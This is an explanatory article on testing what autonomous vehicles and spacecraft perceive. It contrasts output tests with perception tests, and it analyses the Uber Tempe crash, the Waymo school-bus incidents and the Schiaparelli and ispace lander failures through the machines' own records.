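# Testing What an Autonomous System Perceives: Sensors, World Models and the Instruments That Check Them

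## Why correct behaviour does not prove correct perception

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in surroundings its designers could not lay out in advance. Driverless cars, some military drones and planetary landers are examples. These machines have access to their surroundings only through sensors, which produce electrical signals. Software turns the signals into statements about the surroundings, a process engineers call perception, and the machine acts on those statements. The resulting internal picture of the surroundings and the machine's own state is called the world model.

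Perception testing checks a machine's picture of its surroundings against the actual surroundings. An output test judges only what the machine does, such as whether a car stops. It can't establish whether the picture is correct, because a car can stop for a reason that has nothing to do with the person in front of it, or register the person correctly and still drive on.

### From sensor signal to brake

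Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) in a lane 3.5 metres wide. Forty metres ahead, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, 3 metres to the right of the lane's centre, and walks across at 1.4 metres per second.

A driverless car typically carries at least cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses). The camera produces a grid of brightness and colour values, the radar records radio echoes whose shift in frequency shows motion towards or away from the car, and the lidar produces a cloud of points. None of these sensors directly identifies an object as a pedestrian.

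Next, a detection algorithm, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, processes one frame of this data and marks part of it as an object with a type and a position. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out that this step already involves decisions, although a human driver would say only that she saw someone. The software must decide whether a signal indicates anything at all, what kind of thing it is and how many there are. Their study came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that runs research centres for the US government.

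Tracking software calculates a pedestrian's walking speed by linking detections from frame to frame, because a single camera frame does not show it. If the pedestrian is 14 centimetres further left a tenth of a second later, they are moving at 1.4 metres per second. Fusion software merges the results from different sensors, so that the camera's figure and the lidar's cluster of points become one pedestrian. The order of these two steps varies between systems.

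The result goes into the world model. In road vehicles this usually contains an object list that gives the type, position, size and velocity of each nearby object. Here the entry might read "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, 3 metres right, moving left at 1.4 metres per second". Sparrow and colleagues define the world model more broadly, as the database that all the machine's decision functions can use.

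The last component, the planner, chooses the car's actions by extrapolating from the list. At its present speed the car would reach the crossing point after 2.9 seconds. By then the pedestrian would have walked 4 metres and be about 1 metre left of the lane's middle, directly in the car's path. So the planner brakes the car at 2.8 metres per second squared, stopping it 5 metres short. If the pedestrian's entry had been missing from the list, the planner would have used the same arithmetic but treated the road as empty.

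Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish three kinds of error in an object list. An existence error is either a real object that the system missed (a false negative) or a reported object that is not there (a false positive). A state error is a wrong position, size or motion. If the tracker had put the walking speed at 0.3 metres per second, the planner would have computed that the pedestrian would still be outside the lane, 2.1 metres from its middle, when the car came past. A classification error is a wrong type, such as a pedestrian listed as a cyclist, which does harm if the planner drives less cautiously around cyclists.

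### What a perception test consists of

Hoss and colleagues borrow a four-part definition of a test from an earlier survey of driver-assistance testing. The criterion is the statement about the system that the tester wants to check, and the metric turns that statement into a number. The scenario sets the conditions, and the reference serves as the ideal result.

For the pedestrian, the criterion could be that anyone about to enter the lane appears in the object list early enough for the car to brake. A matching metric is the share of runs in which the pedestrian is listed while the car is still at least 40 metres away. The scenario might start as a phrase ("it rains"), then become a parameter (rainfall in millimetres per hour) and finally a value (2 millimetres per hour). Nobody has the ground truth, the exact state of the street, so testers use a better measuring system than the one under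 test as the reference, such as a camera drone above the crossing, and accept that it also makes errors.

A test criterion about pedestrians depends on a definition of a pedestrian, which rules can only partly capture. Machine-learning engineers specify the concept through training examples, so the tester has no complete written description to check the system against.

The metric is also difficult to apply, because anyone counting errors must first decide which listed object corresponds to which real one. The usual method computes the distance between every listed object and every reference object, pairs them to minimise the total distance, and rejects any pair further apart than a threshold, often 2 metres. With that threshold, a pedestrian listed 1.9 metres from her true position counts as found, with a state error, but one listed 2.1 metres away counts as both a missed person and a phantom.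 The score also depends on which objects the reference includes. If it includes people hidden behind a parked lorry, they count as false negatives when the car fails to list them, so the same car scores better if the reference leaves them out.

In an open-loop test, testers replay recorded sensor data through the perception software and compare the resulting object list with the reference. The recording fixes the car's path, so missing a pedestrian doesn't affect how the car moves. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the system's actions change what it senses next. If it detects a pedestrian half a second late, the car brakes later and gets closer, which may make the next detection easier or leave too little distance to stop. Hoss and colleagues confine their review to open-loop tests because engineers can run any number of perception algorithms on the same recording and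 compare them fairly.

Open-loop testing can leave out a lot. The best evidence concerns planners, which researchers also test on recordings. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the common procedure, in which the planner receives recorded data and proposes a path, and its error is the distance between that path and the human driver's. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared such scores with closed-loop driving in simulation and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had reported.

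*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) covers eight driving methods with both open-loop and closed-loop benchmark results. Distance from the human path had a correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop quality, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A composite open-loop score that includes safety checks had a much stronger correlation, 0.90, though the sample was small and the two rankings still disagreed in places. One proposed explanation is a snowball effect, in which small deviations grow into missed traffic signals and blocked roads, but the data do not establish it. These results do not measure object lists directly, but they suggest that an open-loop perception score alone is weak evidence of how the car would have driven.

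### One hundred stops and twelve missing pedestrians

In an invented example, a tester sends a driverless car towards a crossing 100 times while a dummy pedestrian moves into the lane. The car stops short of the dummy every time, so it scores 100% on an output test.

The tester then checks the car's records. In 88 runs, the object list contained the pedestrian dummy and the planner braked for that entry. In the other 12, the dummy was missing from the list throughout the approach, and the car stopped for a van that stood half in the lane just beyond the crossing. Because the planner keeps a wide gap to any stationary obstacle, the car happened to stop short of the dummy too. The pass rate on the perception test is therefore 88%.

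Both figures are correct. The car had no failures in 100 runs, so we can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 3% of runs like these, with the van present. Perception missed the pedestrian in 12 runs, which puts its miss rate between 6% and 20% at the same confidence level. If the van were removed and nothing else in the scene made the planner brake, the collision rate would be roughly the same as that miss rate.

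The 12% is a rough forecast because this was a closed-loop test. The car stopped early for the van, so nobody knows whether the pedestrian would have appeared in the list at 15 metres, in time for an emergency stop. But the tester now knows which experiment to run next, while the output score alone did not show that another experiment was needed.

If the list had instead been correct in all 100 runs and the car had failed to stop in 5, the car would have scored 95% on the output test and 100% on the perception test. Buying better cameras in response would waste the team's money.

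Researchers have also found that a planner can score well without perceiving its surroundings. *nuScenes* is a public collection of recorded city drives that many groups use to score planners in open loop. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a simple network could match the best published planners there without camera images, using only ego status, meaning data on the car's own motion such as its speed and acceleration. This is probably because when a car drives straight on at a steady speed, its last few seconds predict its next few rather well. Such a planner would have failed at once in a closed-loop test with a pedestrian, so the result is evidence against that particular score more than against output tests in general. Still, researchers had used the score to rank systems designed to combine perception with planning.

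### Locating the failure

When a machine does the wrong thing, its behaviour alone does not show which part of the process failed. Sparrow and colleagues divide the machine's decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and add the sensor itself as another possible source of failure. The table below applies their scheme to a car that fails to brake for the pedestrian.

| Location of the failure | What the car's records would show |
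|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The raw data hold no usable trace of the pedestrian, for example because a camera has failed. |
| Flawed perception | The raw data hold the pedestrian, but the object list has no entry or a wrong one. |
| Poor reasoning | The entry is right, but the extrapolation puts the pedestrian clear of the lane before the car arrives. |
| Bad choice | The entry and the extrapolation are right, and the planner selects an action that conflicts with its goals, such as keeping its speed. |

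To tell the second row from the third, a tester needs recordings of what the sensors passed to the perception software and of how the world model changed in response. The tester also has to know what the world model should have contained, which of its contents the later steps rely on, and whether the relevant entry arrived in time to be useful. Sparrow and colleagues did not have such recordings when they wrote about the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car, which investigators were still examining, so they could only list possible causes from several rows of the table.

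An incorrect world model contradicts the ground truth, but an incomplete one may agree with it in every entry and still lack information that a good decision requires. For example, when a car is deciding how to brake, feedback from the drive wheels about their grip on the road may not be enough in all circumstances. On ice, the car might brake much better if its world model also included the temperature, the recent weather or a database of road surfaces. The information can also be too coarse. A record that it rained at some time in the past week is less useful than a record that it has been raining for half an hour.

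The perception test described above misses this kind of failure, because every entry in the object list is correct and the missing temperature has no entry to compare with the reference. An output test on an icy track would immediately show that the stopping distance is too long, but not why. Sparrow and colleagues want developers to look for such gaps early, because the fix may be another sensor or a radio link, which is hard to add late.

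Finding the faulty link does not guarantee that engineers can fix it. The same authors describe a Doppler radar, which detects moving targets by the frequency shift of their echoes. If it misses fast-moving vehicles, it is not working as designed, and engineers should be able to fix it. Slow-moving vehicles are harder to detect because wind-blown objects produce similar echoes. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but also removes real detections, so someone has to choose which error is more acceptable. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, whatever the radar's design. They add that, for many autonomous systems, no theory yet predicts which problems will be easy to fix.

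### Reasons, results and untested situations

Diagnosis is useful to developers whether or not output tests are adequate. The IDA researchers make the stronger claim that testing only a complex autonomous system's outputs cannot show that it is dependable.

What an autonomous system does depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the actions open to it, and there are far too many combinations of these to test. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use. Testers cannot rely on interpolation either, because they cannot assume that the system behaves smoothly between the points they have tested, as Tate (2019) warns in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*. A system that succeeds in light rain and in heavy rain might still fail in moderate rain.

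The process behind a system's results may carry over to new situations even if the results do not. Tate therefore wants evidence about how a system arrived at its correct behaviour, and argues that sound reasons "extrapolate" to cases nobody has tried. In the invented example, the system made 12 of the stops because of a van and the other 88 because it had listed a pedestrian in the lane, which would be a reason to stop at other crossings too.

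Later work for the US military takes the same position. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), also from IDA, argues that testers must obtain and validate a model of what causally drives a system's decisions before they can test its performance with confidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unknown performance in untested scenarios as one consequence of black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect. It recommends, among other methods, cognitive instrumentation, which records a system's internal perception, reasoning and planning data during tests.

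A weakness of this argument is that knowledge of the reasons also comes from a finite number of tests. The object list was right in 88 runs at one crossing in one kind of light. Hoss and colleagues note that neural networks for object detection can react in extreme ways to slight changes in their input, including changes in weather. The perception result therefore also has to be extrapolated, by the same uncertain means.

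Testing perception and planning separately takes fewer tests. Suppose 1,000 combinations of light and weather affect perception and 1,000 traffic situations affect planning. Testing the whole car in every pairing takes a million tests, while testing each part only in the conditions that affect it takes 2,000. The 2,000 tests are enough only if perception errors in a given light do not depend on the traffic situation, and if someone has worked out which errors the planner can tolerate. Those are strong conditions, and a busy street may violate both. Testers cannot run a million drives, but they can check whether these conditions hold.

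### The case for judging by output alone

An output test has the considerable advantage of not requiring access to the machine's internals, which testers often lack. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions had already turned several otherwise transparent military systems into black boxes for testers, and they urge the Department of Defense to secure rights to the decision software and its data. A safety regulator testing a car bought from a dealer probably has less leverage than the department to obtain such access.

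An output test treats all designs alike, including those with no list of detected objects to inspect. Tate's example is PilotNet, a self-steering network from the chip maker Nvidia, which generates steering commands directly from camera images and keeps no internal representation of the terrain. An analysis of the pixels that most influenced PilotNet showed that the road surface had almost no influence, while features marking where the road was not did affect its output. Even in systems with more internal structure, Sparrow and colleagues concede, the division between perception, reasoning and selection is not always clear.

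Testing behaviour measures what the public cares about, since a wrong entry in a database hurts nobody by itself. Hoss and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, and that a perception subsystem can at best be reliable. A car with a patchy object list and a very cautious planner may be safer than one with a better list and an aggressive planner, but a perception score would rank the second car higher.

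The IDA study itself raises the most awkward objection, which is that the correctness of a world model depends on the mission, and contents the system never uses have no operational value. A car's world model can omit a pedestrian walking away on the far pavement without affecting anything the car does, yet a plain count of false negatives gives that omission the same weight as missing a person in the lane. The information most useful to a human driver is also not necessarily the most useful to the machine, so a tester who compares the world model with her own idea of a full picture may be using the wrong standard.

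These objections count against naive perception scores and against replacing output tests with perception tests. They are weaker against using both together, which was roughly the approach of automotive standards by the time of the 2021 review. UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to support their claims about perception with at least the rates of false negatives and false positives, but lets them decide how to carry out the tests. Hoss and colleagues concluded that the published methods could not yet demonstrate dependable perception for mass-produced cars that drive without a human ready to take over.

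Whether output tests are enough depends on how many of the situations the machine will meet can be covered by testing. An anti-lock brake responds to a simple threshold on one well-understood sensor, and Sparrow and colleagues see no need for new methods there, since conventional tests can cover what it will meet. A driverless car in a city will pass thousands of crossings that no tester has visited, and most of them won't have a van parked in the right place.

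## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, read from the car's own records

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

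When Sparrow and colleagues discussed the crash three months later, they had only press reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later obtained the data that Uber's software recorded during the drive. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the data to reconstruct how the software classified the woman, in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

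### The last six seconds

The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's goal and tracking history. The goal was the typical behaviour of that kind of object in that place, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The tracking history was the set of positions where the software had already detected the object.

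The table follows the NTSB's timeline, with speeds converted to kilometres per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Sensor return and label | Predicted path | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects the woman and estimates her speed: "vehicle" | None; not on the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | 72 | Lidar detects an apparently new object: "other" | Stays where it is | No response |
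| 4.2 | 72 | Lidar: "vehicle"; no tracking history | Stays where it is | No response |
| 3.9 | 72 | Lidar: still "vehicle" | Travels along the left lane, next to the car's lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Lidar: switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", losing the history each time | Stays where it is after each switch; left lane while the label holds | No response to her; at 3.6 seconds, plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
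| 2.6 | 72 | Lidar: "bicycle"; no tracking history | Stays where it is | No response |
| 2.5 | 72 | Lidar: still "bicycle" | Travels along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 70 | Lidar: "other"; no tracking history | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Lidar: "bicycle"; no tracking history | Travels in the car's lane, fully on its path | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
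| 0.2 | 65 | Lidar: still "bicycle" | Unchanged | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | | The operator takes the wheel, which disengages the software |

The car would have done well on a test that counted only existence errors, because it detected the woman 107 metres away and tracked her until the impact. It would also have passed the 40-metre test proposed earlier for an imaginary crossing, if that test didn't check how the car labelled her.

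### How a changing label hid a steady walk

Uber had designed the software to ignore an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. In Tempe the label kept changing, and after most changes the software had only one position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed. It therefore predicted that the object would stay there.

The lost history probably does not explain everything. The NTSB's timeline lists only changes, so the label "bicycle" and the left-lane prediction both lasted from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Throughout that second, the software was accumulating a history of a woman walking across the road, yet it still predicted that she would travel along it. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it had assigned to a bicycle than to the motion it had measured.

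Labelling her a pedestrian might have helped, even though Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk because its designers had not provided for jaywalking. If the software had kept that label on her continuously, it could have predicted her path across the road from her observed velocity. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and the timeline does not show why. The NTSB attributes this failure in one passage to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

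### The delay before braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it added this step because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

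If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the software braked up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the operator got no warning when the delay began, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

At the start of the delay, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed nearly 27 metres to stop, even if its brakes had reached that rate instantly. Without the delay, the car would have hit her more slowly, or she might have got clear, but it could not have stopped in time within Uber's limits. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking steadily at about 2.7 metres per second squared, but its wrong predictions used up most of that time.

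Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

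The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and up again one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

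### Four explanations and one record

Sparrow and colleagues had suggested four reasons why the car might have detected the woman without stopping, and called them purely speculative.

The software mislabeled the pedestrian throughout, but every label it used stood for something the car would avoid if it was in the way. It did not mistake her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, as was first suggested. The planner tried to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. The wrong labels mattered because the system used the goals attached to them to predict her path, and because it discarded the history of her movement each time the label changed.

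The software might instead have misjudged her position relative to the road. The record shows no sign of this. The software placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and fully in its path at 1.2 seconds, as expected for someone walking across. But this is a weak check, because the NTSB took her earlier positions from the car's own data and had no independent measurements to compare them with.

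The software had extrapolated her path wrongly, predicting that she would never enter the car's lane. Another suggested explanation was that it had predicted she would clear the lane before the car arrived. That explanation correctly placed the error in the extrapolation, but an engineer who took it literally would have looked for a mistake in the timing of a crossing that the software had never predicted.

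The final possible explanation, that the software recognised the hazard and left the response to the driver, mostly fits the last 1.2 seconds before impact, although the software labelled the pedestrian a "bicycle". It had identified no hazard in the previous 4.4 seconds.

The crash therefore combined flawed perception, poor prediction and a deliberate restriction on braking. Even with the car's records, the line between perception and prediction is partly a matter of definition. Listing a moving woman as stationary is an error about her motion, which belongs to perception, but the NTSB describes the loss of her tracking history as part of path prediction.

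A failed sensor is a much less likely explanation. The software reported no sensor faults during the trip, and Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber stated that the new version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This suggests that the original sensor data contained enough information to identify her. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer held back emergency braking, but it contained other changes too, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Uber also wrote it after the crash, so its success on this known case is weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

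Uber, the company under investigation, supplied all this evidence about perception, including a playback of the sensor information. Its chief of staff for self-driving also belonged to the NTSB's working group on the car's automation. The speeds in Uber's data matched those in Volvo's control modules, but investigators could not check the labels in the same way because Volvo's driver-assistance system was off and had recorded nothing about its operation.

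### What video alone would have shown

Video filmed from outside the car could not have shown which of the four explanations was correct, because in all four, the car drives toward the woman without braking hard.

The film would also have shown the car slowing from 72 to 63 kilometres per hour in the last two and a half seconds. The NTSB attributes this to the right turn that the planner had prepared for at the next junction, but a viewer could easily mistake it for a late reaction to the woman.

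The car's forward-facing video is also misleading, because it understates how early the pedestrian could be detected. She becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, shoes first, but radar had detected her more than three seconds earlier. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably more than the video showed. A police officer driving the same Volvo at walking pace spotted a colleague in similar dark clothes, with a bicycle, while still 194 metres from the impact site.

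### What 50,000 runs had measured

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators used a tablet to mark unusual actions by the car. After taking control of the car, they could classify the event as critical or not. Staff regularly reviewed parts of the camera footage.

Uber also recorded 37 crashes and other incidents across its fleet in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. One test car struck a bent bollard, and another hit a parked car after its operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car.

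No test car on that list hit a pedestrian. Even if every run had used the same software in the same conditions, 50,000 runs without such a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as one in roughly 17,000 runs. The measures also depended mostly on something going visibly wrong. If the software relabelled a pedestrian ten times while she waited at the kerb, the car would still drive past without incident, and the operator would have nothing to mark.

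Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train them to look out for jaywalkers. Its software, however, assigned jaywalkers no goal. If an operator braked in time for a jaywalker, the run ended safely whether or not the software had predicted the crossing. Someone would have had to check the recorded labels and predictions to find out whether it had.

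Until autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, a second employee sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitoring the car's path and noting unexpected behaviour. Uber then gave both employees' jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.

### Stopped school buses

By 2025, US investigators were examining a failure by Waymo's driverless robotaxis, which stopped for school buses that were letting children on or off but then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

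In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off. In November, an NHTSA email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited 19 similar incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented.

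A car that does this may have failed to recognise the bus, missed its flashing lights, or recognised both and decided to go anyway. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in, Waymo explained that its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move on.

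The problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. The new predictions caused an existing rule to apply where it should not. On this account, the software had perceived the bus well enough to yield to it, so a test that compared the object list with the street might have found no error. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus, and finished updating the cars on 17 November. The company knew of 12 police or other official citations linked to the behaviour, and of no collisions.

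On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin again stopped for a school bus and then passed it while the bus's stop arms were out. The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) point to a different cause. After stopping, the car sent a message asking a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on.

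The two failures would look alike to a bystander, but the November update was not designed to correct a wrong answer from Michigan. The question suggests that the software could not identify what it was looking at on its own, although it may equally have been a routine request for confirmation. The board had not yet determined a probable cause. Five vehicles besides the Waymo also passed the bus.

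### What the law requires a car to remember

Recording perception data was voluntary in the United States at the time of the Tempe crash. The NTSB notes that federal guidance from 2017 listed data recording among 12 safety elements, but did not require developers to follow any of them.

International rules have focused on control. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Such a log would have recorded the operator taking the wheel in Tempe 0.02 seconds before impact, but none of the perception system's earlier labels.

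In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA under its Standing General Order 2021-01. This duty is separate from any duty to store the car's object list. A crash report can lead to an investigation, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows. But passing a school bus without touching anyone is not a crash, and NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report.

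The regulator has to ask a car's operator for records of what the car perceived. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, NHTSA demands video from at least 30 seconds before each suspected violation until 30 seconds after it. Alongside the video, Waymo must show the car's planned paths and the trajectories it predicted for other road users, synchronised with their speeds. Failure to comply can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

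Waymo has to add further views of perception only where the standard package does not fully explain the car's behaviour. In Tempe, the standard package would have shown predictions that jumped between a standstill and the left lane, but NHTSA would have needed the extra views to see the changing labels that produced them. NHTSA also cannot use the letter to obtain data that the company has not kept.

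## Two landers that misjudged their own altitude

Uber's software in Tempe misjudged another person's movement. Errors about a machine's own position, speed or attitude (the way it is pointing) can spread further, because software uses these values to interpret its other measurements. Such errors caused the European Space Agency (ESA) to lose its Schiaparelli lander on Mars in 2016 and the Japanese company ispace to lose its first Moon lander in 2023. Each craft had a working altimeter but still calculated an altitude that was wrong by kilometres, so its world model was incorrect rather than incomplete.

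### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

ESA built Schiaparelli to test a Mars landing ahead of a mission planned for 2020. An inertial measurement unit measured the craft's rotation and acceleration, and a radar measured its distance and speed relative to the ground. A sun sensor supplied the attitude before the craft entered the atmosphere. After that, the software updated the attitude by adding up the measured rotation, so any measurement error carried over into later estimates.

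On 19 October 2016, Schiaparelli's parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The craft swung about 2.5 times a second and briefly turned faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure. *ExoMars 2016*, by ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), reports the official inquiry's finding that the unit then raised a flag to show it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the craft was rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. This made the estimated attitude wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the craft were hanging almost upside down.

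At a steady 150 degrees per second, a rate chosen here for illustration, an error of that size builds up in 1.1 seconds. Engineers believed that the flag lasted only 15 milliseconds, which would add about 2 degrees at the same rate, but nobody had measured its duration when the unit was delivered. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

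The false attitude did no harm until the radar came on, almost a minute later. The radar measured distance correctly, but software must convert that distance into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. For a single beam pointing straight down, the cosine is 1, so a distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of 4 kilometres. At an angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so the same distance gives an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

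The software compared the radar with the inertial data, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. Its designers had planned only for a radar fault, and they had reasoned that the craft couldn't land without radar. So after five seconds the software used the radar data anyway, combined with the false attitude estimate.

| Time (UTC) | What the craft did | Condition in the software |
|---|---|---|
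| 14:46:46 | Began using radar in its altitude estimate | The comparison had failed for over five seconds |
| 14:46:49 | Released the parachute and back shell | Estimated altitude was below the release limit |
| 14:46:51 | Fired its braking thrusters | The parachute phase had ended |
| 14:46:54 | Shut the thrusters off, about 3.7 kilometres up | Estimated energy was below the shut-off limit |
| 14:47:28 | Hit the ground at about 150 metres per second | |

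According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for three seconds instead of 30. The shut-off rule added the craft's potential energy to its kinetic energy. The estimated altitude of −3.6 kilometres gave a potential energy of about −13,200 joules per kilogram in Martian gravity. Even at the craft's eventual impact speed, its kinetic energy would have been only 11,250 joules per kilogram, so the total was negative. The software behaved as if the craft had landed and switched on the surface instruments during the fall.

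The inquiry recommended simple checks, such as whether the altitude was negative or had dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the craft had been upside down. The board believed that Schiaparelli carried enough instruments to attempt a safe landing even after the attitude error, for example by using the radar to work out which way was down.

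### A soft landing five kilometres up

ispace's lander began its descent on 26 April 2023, from about 100 kilometres above the Moon. When ispace (2023) analysed the flight data, it found that the lander had completed its entire planned deceleration. At the scheduled landing time it was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, and its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. Judged by speed and attitude alone, this was a good landing.

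The error began at the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the company's briefing that the altitude measured by the laser rangefinder rose sharply, and correctly. The reading differed from the software's estimate by more than the software allowed, so the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored its readings from then on. ispace had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed.

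The cliff accounts for 3 of the 5 kilometres. ispace's release doesn't explain the other 2. Drift is a plausible source, because small errors in speed accumulate when software calculates altitude without an altimeter.

At 1 metre per second, the lander would have needed about another 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of propellant first and fell. A 5-kilometre fall in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres per second, which fits the impact speed of over 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reported.

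### How an estimator discards a correct reading

Many navigation systems use a Kalman filter. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019) describes it as a way to estimate a system's current state from its previous state, a model of the system and new measurements, allowing for noise in those measurements. In each cycle the filter predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. Engineers often add a test, called residual editing, that discards any reading too far from the prediction.

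A hypothetical lander descends at 50 metres per second and gets one altimeter reading per second. Its software puts the typical error (the standard deviation) at 40 metres for its predicted altitude and 30 metres for the altimeter reading. The two errors are independent, so the typical difference between prediction and reading is √(40² + 30²), or 50 metres. The software discards any reading that differs from the prediction by more than four times that, or 200 metres.

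| Situation | Predicted (m) | True (m) | Reading (m) | Difference (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter glitch | 5,000 | 5,010 | 2,100 | −2,900 | Discarded, rightly |
| One second later | 4,950 | 4,960 | 4,965 | +15 | Accepted |
| After a minute without readings | 1,960 | 2,260 | 2,255 | +295 | Discarded, wrongly |
| One second later | 1,910 | 2,215 | 2,215 | +305 | Discarded, wrongly |

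An accepted reading moves the estimate by 64% of the difference, because 40² is 64% of 50². Accepting the glitch would have lowered the estimate by 1,856 metres, so the test prevented a serious error. The good reading a second later raised the estimate by about 10 metres, to the true altitude.

During the minute without altimeter readings, the engine braked slightly harder than the software assumed. The lander descended at 45 metres per second while its estimated altitude fell at 50, which left the estimate 300 metres too low. When the altimeter came back, the software rejected its correct readings. Nothing else could correct the estimate, so the error kept growing by 5 metres a second.

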